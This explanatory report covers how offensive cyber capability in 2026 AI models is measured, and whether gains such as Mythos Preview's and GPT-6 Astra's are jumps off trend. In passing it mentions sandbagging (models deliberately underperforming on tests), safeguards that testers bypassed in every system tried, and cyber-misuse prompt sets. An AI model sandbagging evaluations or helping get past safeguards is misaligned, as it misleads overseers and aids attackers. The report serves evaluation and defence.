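# Measuring jumps in offensive cyber capability between AI model generations

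## What is offensive capability, and how is it tested?

Offensive cyber capability is how well an AI system can find flaws in software, exploit them and carry out attacks on computer networks. The systems discussed here are large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, which can write and run code when connected to a computer. The same skills also help defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

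Systematic measurement of offensive cyber capability is only a few years old. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. As models improved, its staff made the tests harder, moving from questions in a chat window to puzzles and then to attacks on whole simulated networks. Two models stood out in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in Claude Mythos Preview's scores on many tests, and in September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". A jump is a gain between successive models that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts. Whether a given gain counts as a jump depends a good deal on what the tests measure.

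### Three abilities

An attacker first has to find a vulnerability, which is a software flaw they could use. A vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about is called a zero-day. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is input or code that uses the vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating these as one ability, because a new model may improve greatly at building exploits but much less at finding vulnerabilities. Even a good exploit may not be enough. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how attackers must also find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and move through the network towards their target. A single campaign can occupy human operators for days or weeks.

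Exploiting a flaw in a program can be much harder than finding it. Suppose a program stores items in a hundred numbered slots and returns the item in whichever slot a user requests, but its programmer forgot to make it reject numbers above a hundred. An attentive reader of the code will notice the missing check, and entering 101 makes the program crash, which proves that the flaw is real. But the crash doesn't give an intruder access to anything. To steal a password, the intruder would have to work out what is in memory beyond the last slot, find a way to get the password stored there at the right moment, and cope with a defense that rearranges memory each time the program starts. Each step depends on the one before, and a mistake in any of them causes another crash.

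Noticing the missing check mostly means recognising a common mistake, while getting the keys takes a plan with many exact steps, so a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, make the same distinction between an exploit and a "proof-of-concept", which shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, report that the strongest models of February 2026 could barely build exploits even with most defences switched off. The two abilities do help each other, however. A model that can build an exploit can test whether a suspected bug is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised few false alarms.

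Carrying an attack through a network is a separate skill. The model must keep track of what it has learned on each machine, choose where to go next and abandon approaches that do not work. Some steps need no new exploit because a badly configured system already allows access. According to IAPS, models before Mythos Preview tended to lose track of what they were doing as operations grew longer, and kept repeating approaches that had already failed.

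### Four kinds of test

A capture-the-flag test (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle. The model solves it by breaking into a small target and retrieving a hidden string, the "flag". AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", but even the hardest puzzles test particular skills in isolation.

Exploit-building tests give the model a vulnerability that the maintainers have already repaired, along with the unrepaired software. Two such tests appeared in the spring of 2026. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. ExploitGym has nearly 900 flaws in V8, in the core of the Linux operating system, and in other programs. Because the model is given the flaw, its score is weak evidence of how well it can find flaws.

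A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack through many linked steps. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about twenty hours. Its designers deliberately built in a route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer, better defended range that has no such route.

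A bug hunt is a search for unknown vulnerabilities in software that people actually use. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models, describes a suite of such tests called FrontierCyber in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In it, the model receives a goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. Bug hunts come closest to an attacker's real work, but they lack an answer key, so a failure can mean that the model missed a flaw or that there was none to find.

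### One run, from task to score

ExploitGym is a useful example because Cheng and colleagues describe its parts in some detail. The evaluator first chooses a model and must specify the exact checkpoint, because developers save many versions of a model during training and these can differ a lot. Epoch AI traced part of the public argument about Mythos Preview to testers scoring different checkpoints, with some using an early one and others the much stronger April version.

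For the task, the evaluator gives the model the vulnerable source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. A copy of the program runs on a separate machine. The model must run code on that machine with privileges that the target's security should deny it, and use those privileges to retrieve a newly generated flag.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator runs it in a scaffold (many sources say "harness"), which is software that gives it memory and tools. The tools are ones that human researchers use, such as debuggers. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes another command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times. ExploitBench runs every model in the same scaffold, while ExploitGym lets each developer's models use the scaffold that the developer recommends. A shared scaffold may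 suit one model badly, but separate scaffolds make it harder to tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the models.

Each run needs a limit, often a token budget, which caps how much text the model may process and produce in one attempt. Tokens are words or pieces of words. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier CTFs, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for its ranges. ExploitBench instead stops after 300 turns of the loop, and the standard ExploitGym run lasts two hours. Two ExploitGym scores may come from rather different tests, because OpenAI ran it with a token cap and no time limit, on a version with 869 tasks, while Cheng and colleagues' version had 898.

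A model can behave differently from one attempt to the next, so evaluators repeat each task. AISI averaged results over five attempts on its CTFs and, for the leading models, ten attempts on The Last Ones.

A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. In ExploitGym, a program checks the flag, and a second AI model reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the exploit used the intended flaw or an easier one. ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, using automatic checks for sixteen capabilities that lead up to full control. Graders make mistakes. OpenAI found that the public grader for another test, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash, and replaced that part of the grader.

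### What goes into a score

The simplest score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a particular task, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task on one attempt in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of about 89%. This calculation works for individual tasks, but applying it to an average over many tasks gives wrong answers. For example, a model that always solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the other eight also has a pass@1 of 20%, but its pass@10 is still 20%.

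AISI generally reports the average over single attempts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has reported pass@16 on its internal cyber ranges. Pass@k matters more for an attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed, while an attacker whose first failure would raise the alarm needs a high pass@1.

A test is saturated when models score so close to the highest attainable mark that it no longer separates them. That mark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% of its flaws allow full code execution under the default settings, so a model that exploited two thirds of them might already have reached the maximum score. OpenAI has retired its older CTFs because they are saturated.

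Contamination occurs when a test's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, which inflates its score. The risk is high in exploit-building tests because people write publicly about old vulnerabilities. OpenAI describes one ExploitBench task in which GPT-6 Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that instead. OpenAI has since assembled a new set of flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended.

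Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts, and further training. It can be as simple as a message urging the model to continue if it stops with much of its budget unused, as in one variant of ExploitBench.

A model's demonstrated capability is what it did in a given test, under a given level of elicitation. Its latent capability is what it could do with better elicitation, whether or not any test has shown it. No test can establish latent capability directly, which is why OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on the ranges when its 100 million tokens ran out. A model might also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Contamination can have the opposite effect, because a score that rests on remembered answers can overstate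 what the model would do against an unfamiliar target. When it does, the score is not a lower bound.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block misuse. On a test, a refusal looks like a failure. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted its refusals as successes, so the model's real level was somewhere in between. Refusals distort comparisons between generations most, because generations differ in how readily they refuse. On a set of prompts designed to get round the safeguards against cyber misuse, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Testing the public versions of both would therefore partly measure how readily they refuse.

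A second reason to measure a model's underlying ability is that its safeguards can be bypassed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found a way past the safeguards in every system they tried. An attacker who did the same could use the model's underlying ability.

Evaluators disable a model's safety classifiers or obtain a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests. The results therefore describe the model without these safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its figures do not reflect performance with the safeguards used in public deployment. OpenAI attached a similar note to its early Astra results, which came from a restricted form of access meant for defensive security work. The public product would most likely refuse the same requests.

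### Who tests, and which models

Developers test first and have the fullest access, including to checkpoints that are never released. They also have a stake in the results, and sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. AISI, which is outside the industry, has studied more than thirty leading systems and designed its newer ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. IAPS wants more funding for CAISI, arguing that most evaluations still rely mainly on developers' own reporting. Firms such as Irregular are only partly independent, since they work with the developers whose models they assess. University groups led the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

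The comparison between generations covers seven models, all from 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported the release of GPT-5.5. For its successors, this report uses the dates of their system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. These include OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

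| Model | Developer | Date (2026) | Access at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February | General release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | Paying ChatGPT users |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Released as successor to Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 9 July | Earlier preview for a few trusted partners, at the US government's request |
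| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | General release, with advanced security work limited to selected testers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Released as successor to GPT-6 Astra |

About two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, and eight weeks separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra.

### Why a jump matters more than steady growth

Even fast growth leaves room for planning if it is steady. AISI's trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long human experts need for it. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. Anyone who trusts this trend can estimate what attackers' tools will be able to do in a year, and decide how strong a model's safeguards must be by then, how tightly to guard the model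 itself and how quickly to install security patches. If a new model jumps ahead by six months' worth of growth, there are six months less to carry out all of these plans.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached its highest risk level. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

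Defenders outside the laboratory have less control over the timetable. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its confirmed exploitation fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. In a survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15% installed patches monthly or more often. Many defenders had already fallen behind while offensive capability was growing steadily, and a jump leaves them further behind. After AISI published its Zero Energy results, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the National Cyber Security Centre's view that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But hospitals and public utilities often cannot take their systems offline to install a patch.

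## When is a gain a jump rather than the next point on a trend?

New models nearly always outscore older ones, so whether a record score is a jump depends on how far it lies above the earlier trend. That distance is more useful when stated in months of progress than in percentage points, which mean little to anyone who does not know the test.

This way of measuring comes from the history of technology. The research group AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead and whether AI might do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looks for sudden advances in 38 trends, from the length of bridges to the energy of explosives. For each new record, it calculates how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In an example from the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*,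 a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so after subtracting the five years that passed, the invention is 95 years early.

AI Impacts calls an advance a moderate discontinuity if it is ten years or more ahead of the previous trend, and a large one if it is a hundred years or more ahead. By this measure, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. But an advance can be famous without being a discontinuity. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in the two previous years' competitions. Chess programs showed no discontinuity between 1984 and 2018.

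The researchers also called an advance "robust" if they judged that it broke with a clear trend. Only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities were robust. The rest followed records so sparse or scattered that a point far from the trend line was not very surprising. A ten-year threshold is useless for AI models, which have only a few years of records. The idea of robustness still applies, so a jump has to be large compared with the uncertainty in the trend.

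### Turning scores into months

If a quantity rises by the same amount every month, the calculation is a simple division:

months ahead = (observed − predicted) ÷ monthly gain.

Other quantities grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. For those,

months ahead = doubling time × log2(observed ÷ predicted).

A model's lead over the old trend, in months, is the number of doublings between its predicted and observed time horizons, multiplied by the trend's doubling time. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the observed horizon divided by the predicted one. Suppose time horizons double every 4.7 months, and the trend predicts a horizon of 2 hours for a new model, which then reaches 6 hours. That is three times the prediction, or about 1.58 doublings, so the model is about 7.4 months ahead of the trend.

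The prediction should come from a line fitted only to earlier models, because including the new model would pull the line towards it and make the jump look smaller. The distance from that line shows how far the best models are ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts instead measures from the last record, which shows how much the newest model added. For example, a model might be six months ahead of the line, and its successor, released two months later, might also be six months ahead. By AI Impacts' method, the successor made no jump, because it gained only what two months of the old trend would have brought.

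Percentage scores fit neither formula well, because they flatten out as they approach 100%. AISI avoids this by converting its scores into time horizons, and Epoch AI by combining many tests into an index.

### How AISI measures time horizons

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) sets out the method. It starts with AISI's CTFs, or "narrow tasks", which cover skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into web applications. AISI measured task length by timing human experts on over a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

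AISI then runs each model on the tasks in a simple scaffold, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Models tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer, so AISI fits a falling curve to the results and finds the length at which success drops to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes, measured by how long an expert takes rather than how long the model works. AISI therefore expects the model, with 2.5 million tokens, to solve four out of five tasks of that length, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite.

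Finally, AISI plots the horizons of the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to get the doubling time. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 80% and 50% success. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months.

The 8-month and 4.7-month estimates cover different periods. The 8-month figure, which AISI's trends report gives as an upper bound, covers a rise from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but some of it probably comes from leaving out the slower early years.

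In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counted their gains among the largest jumps in offensive capability since AISI began testing.

AISI could not say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, and AISI can only estimate it with tasks that the model often fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The results therefore put almost no upper bound on either model's horizon. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

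AISI also timed few people on the six long tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. Six tasks are a small sample, and if they happen to suit AI models unusually well, the estimated horizons are too long.

The earlier trend is better supported than the new points. It is also based on few models, but when AISI left out any one of them, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the worked example above, with the same prediction of 2 hours, that range would put the model between 6.5 and 7.9 months ahead. The token limit matters more than any single model. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

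### Do other estimates agree?

AISI borrowed the time-horizon method from METR, a research non-profit that developed it for software engineering. Peters, an independent researcher, may have been the first to apply it to several cyber benchmarks. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks whose tasks ranged from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of 6 minutes at 50% success, and that horizons were doubling about every 5 months. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed the weaknesses of this work: each model had a single attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions.

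Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a larger study in 2026 with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019, but every 5.7 months for those since 2024. With 2 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours at 50% success.

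| Estimate | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Previous five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | From 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, via The Decoder | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
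| METR's software tasks, as analysed by AISI | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

The estimates that start in 2024 agree fairly well, considering that they use different tasks and success rates. Their doubling times range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, so a model with three times the predicted horizon is 6.7 to 9 months ahead of the trend.

The horizons themselves agree much less. For mid-2025, AISI put the 50% horizon at over an hour, while Peters put it at 6 minutes. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months at the rate Peters found. Comparing a new model's horizon on AISI's tasks with the trend on Peters's would therefore show a large jump even if the model were on trend. Stating a gain in months makes sense only when the new model and its predecessors were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions.

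### Putting many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's index, the Cyber-ECI, avoids depending on a single suite. It combines about fifteen cyber tests, although no model has taken all of them. The method adapts one from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on three numbers:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its ability is one unit higher, it scores 73% on a test with a slope of 1, and 95% on a test with a slope of 3. A test has a steep slope when its tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

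A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the formula's predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. This links models that have never taken the same test. If models A and B share one test, and B and C share another, B's scores connect A with C. The scale is arbitrary, because adding five to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fix one test at a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. A gap of half a unit has no meaning on its own, but dividing it by the rate of progress converts it into a length of time.

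The general index covers 179 models and 38 tests, most of which have nothing to do with security. The calculation uses no dates, yet the ability of the best models rises in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ability also closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Linear growth on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, and the two formulas for months ahead measure much the same thing.

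For offensive capability, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the Cyber-ECI since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The 7-month estimate is for the April version of Mythos Preview, not the weaker early checkpoint.

Whether 3 months is a lot depends on how far ordinary models stray from the trend. On Epoch AI's general index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, which came out about three months earlier. By AI Impacts' method, that put o1 2 months ahead of the trend. The next record-holder, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only 2 points in over three months, which put it almost as far behind. Each score is uncertain by a few points. If the Cyber-ECI is about as noisy, GPT-5.5's lead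 is not much more than normal variation, while Mythos Preview's is well outside it.

Epoch AI's verdict on GPT-5.5 is more cautious than AISI's, but the two measure different things. AISI's suite could hardly separate GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview because both solved nearly everything in it. Epoch AI had newer tests on which models could still score higher. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four of Epoch AI's sources: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-Bench, which is Anthropic's test of attacks on blockchain programs.

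The index gives one number for offensive capability, but most of its tests concern exploits, so the 7-month figure is weak evidence about finding vulnerabilities. One of the tests is about defence. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar ones roughly doubles its influence on the index, and Epoch AI enters AISI's puzzles as four separate tests, one for each level of difficulty.

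The size of a jump is also hard to measure when older models score close to zero on a hard new test and one new model does well. The estimated gap in ability then depends heavily on the test's slope, which is hard to estimate from such scores. If the old models score 3% and the new one scores 70%, the gap is 4.3 units with a slope of 1 but 1.1 units with a slope of 4. Results from other tests narrow the range, but the remaining uncertainty may be one reason the interval for Mythos Preview is so wide.

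### Choices that change the verdict

Even if scores had no measurement error, two analysts could disagree about whether a gain is a jump because they drew the earlier trend differently. The trend's start date has the largest effect. On Epoch AI's general index, models without reasoning gained 6 points a year, while the best models since September 2024 gained 14. A score 7 points above the prediction is therefore 6 months ahead of the trend at the faster rate and 14 months ahead at the slower one.

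In practice the difference is even greater, because a slower trend also predicts a lower score. Suppose the best horizon was 1 hour and a model released 4.7 months later reaches 6 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the trend predicts 2 hours and the model is 7.4 months ahead. With AISI's older doubling time of 8 months, the trend predicts only 1.5 hours and the same model is 16 months ahead. Starting the trend with the first reasoning models is therefore the cautious choice. AISI's 4.7-month estimate and Epoch AI's line since early 2025 both exclude the slow early years.

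Whether a gain counts as a jump can depend on the shape assumed for the trend. AI Impacts found that the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. With few models and a short history, it is hard to rule out that the trend was already curving upwards before the supposed jump.

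Analysts also have to decide whose models to include. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own progress on the general index and finds more than 8 months of progress in 2 months, a jump of more than 6 months. But a developer that has fallen behind can make a large gain just by catching up with its rivals. When Ho and colleagues ranked the top ten models, they were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over 4 months of progress. A developer that moved from the back of that group to the front would appear to have made a 4-month jump over its own record, while the best score in the industry would hardly change.

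Comparing a model with the best from any developer avoids this problem, and it is the right comparison for defenders, who have to worry about the strongest model an attacker could use. But comparing it with the same developer's previous model is better for finding out why a jump happened, because more of the training method is likely to have stayed the same.

Whether a gain looks like a jump also depends on how models are dated. Most trends use release dates, but a model may be finished months before its release. If a developer holds a model back for three months, its apparent lead shrinks by three months. Delays distort the comparison only when they vary between models, since an equal delay shifts the whole trend. They may well vary if developers spend longer testing their most dangerous models or give some users early access. Release dates are better for tracking what attackers can use.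 The date when training finished would be better for measuring the pace of research, but outsiders seldom know it. AISI adds that a later version of the same model can noticeably raise its estimates, so the date when a model name was first released can also mislead.

Researchers can measure the gap between models without drawing a trend by finding an older model that performs about as well as a newer one. In its July comparison, AISI matched each open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, with an older closed model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, which put it 4 months behind. On cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which put it about 7 months behind. This method cannot measure how far ahead a record-breaking model is at release, because no older model matches it, but it can later show how long other models took to catch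 up.

### An isolated break or a faster trend?

When AISI reported on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it could not tell whether they were "an isolated break" or part of "a new, faster trend". A single point above the line fits both. To see why, take the model that reached 6 hours when the trend predicted 2. After another 4.7 months, the old trend would predict 4 hours. What the best model can do by then depends on what happened after the jump:

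| After the jump | Best horizon 4.7 months later | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 6 hours | 2.7 months |
| Growth at the old rate | 12 hours | 7.4 months |
| Growth at twice the old rate | 24 hours | 12.1 months |

The first point is the same in all three cases, but which case it is matters a lot for planning. Defenders lose a fixed number of months to a single break, whereas with a faster trend they lose more time with every new model.

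Jumps have sometimes marked the start of faster growth. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend. Records had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterward rose by 129 a year. A superconducting material discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the temperature at which it worked, and progress then became about fourteen times as fast. AI Impacts, which had decades of later records to work from, treated a faster rate as the new trend only after two discontinuities in a row.

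Ho and colleagues tested whether statistics could give an earlier warning. They simulated models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed, then fitted a line with one bend and compared its slope before and after the bend. With a realistic amount of noise, they detected the change within 2 to 3 months. But when progress was steady, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using it only to flag cases for closer study.

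The method also detected a bend in the progress of real models in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models appeared. Progress after the bend was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the method's threshold of 2. Offensive capability is harder to track this way because far fewer models have taken the relevant tests.

Anthropic made a similar comparison for Mythos Preview on its own general index, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It split the trend at a chosen earlier model and divided the slope after the split by the slope before it. Ho and colleagues instead estimate the bend's location from the data. Analysts who choose the split after seeing the scores can easily pick the one that makes the acceleration look greatest.

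Claude Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI judged it only modestly better. Mythos 5 scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular in which models must carry out whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These scores look more like one jump followed by steady growth than like two jumps.

The results for GPT-6 Astra in September point the other way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven runs, and a fault in the test equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra then completed all twelve of its runs.

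Chance cannot explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all twelve attempts, so its success rate is probably below about 22%, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its attempts, so its rate is probably above about 76%. But nobody can convert this gap into months of progress, because Zero Energy is new and has no earlier trend, and three models that score either zero or close to the maximum are too little to estimate one. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better than GPT-6 Astra or hardly better at all, since both score at or near the maximum. ExploitBench helped to show how far ahead Mythos Preview was, but it cannot measure improvement beyond GPT-6 Astra, which has a perfect score.

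Two large gains within five months make an isolated break less likely. But they do not quite meet AI Impacts' rule, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came between them and no published trend yet puts the April and September models on the same scale. Epoch AI's June calculation predates GPT-6 Astra, and in late November the latest time-horizon estimate listed on the AISI blog was from July. A new estimate would need longer tasks, with enough people timed on them to show where the latest models begin to fail.

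## Can the scoring make steady progress look like a jump?

An all-or-nothing test gives no credit for partial progress, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't show how far it got. If it nearly succeeded each time, a fairly small improvement could have produced GPT-6 Astra's string of successes.

### The mirage argument

The best-known version of this argument concerns language models in general. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the models.

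Suppose a model has to add two numbers and gets credit only if every digit of the answer is right. If the answer has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy = p^L.

As models grow, p may rise smoothly while p^L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Scoring by the number of wrong digits gives a much smoother curve, because it gives credit for each correct digit.

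Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers counted errors in the same answers, the improvement was steady. The small models had seemed incapable because the test had too few questions to distinguish a low success rate from zero. When the researchers generated more questions, these models did better than chance.

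In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps on purpose by requiring image-recognition networks to classify several images in a row without a mistake. The networks were improving smoothly, but under this requirement they seemed to acquire a new ability suddenly.

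*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes a similar case on multi-step problems. Among nineteen models, those trained with less than a certain amount of computing scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that threshold. The researchers could use the weaker models' results to predict how accurate the strongest would be at every intermediate step, but not at the last step, a simple division. They suspect that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

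### A 32-step attack

Suppose a model has to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones in order, with one try at each step and the same independent probability p of success. Its chance of completing the whole attack is p^32. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes about 3% of its attacks, and one that is 98% reliable completes about 52%. This fivefold drop in the failure rate per step makes complete attacks about fifteen times as common.

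The table shows what happens if every new generation halves the failure rate per step, which is about as steady as progress can be.

| Failure rate per step | Complete 32-step attacks | Average steps completed | Length of attack completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 3.1 steps |
| 10% | 3.4% | 8.7 | 6.6 steps |
| 5% | 19% | 15.3 | 13.5 steps |
| 2.5% | 44% | 21.7 | 27.4 steps |
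| 1.25% | 67% | 26.2 | 55.1 steps |

An evaluator who gave each of the five models ten attempts and counted only complete attacks would typically record zero, zero, two, four and seven successes. The third model would seem to have acquired a new ability. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly, but it still exaggerates changes in reliability, because a model that fails at step 9 never attempts step 10.

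The last column is a time horizon measured in steps instead of minutes, and it doubles each time, as it should with steady progress. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) makes the same point about tasks timed in minutes. If every minute carries the same risk of failure, success falls exponentially with task length, and halving the risk doubles the time horizon. Time horizons remove much of the distortion, as long as the suite has tasks of many different lengths. Epoch AI's index does too, because it allows for how steeply scores rise on each test. Both methods put Mythos Preview well above the trend, so all-or-nothing scoring is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

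Time horizons can also create false jumps. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's suite has too few long tasks to rule out a similar range among them in which difficulty barely rises with length.

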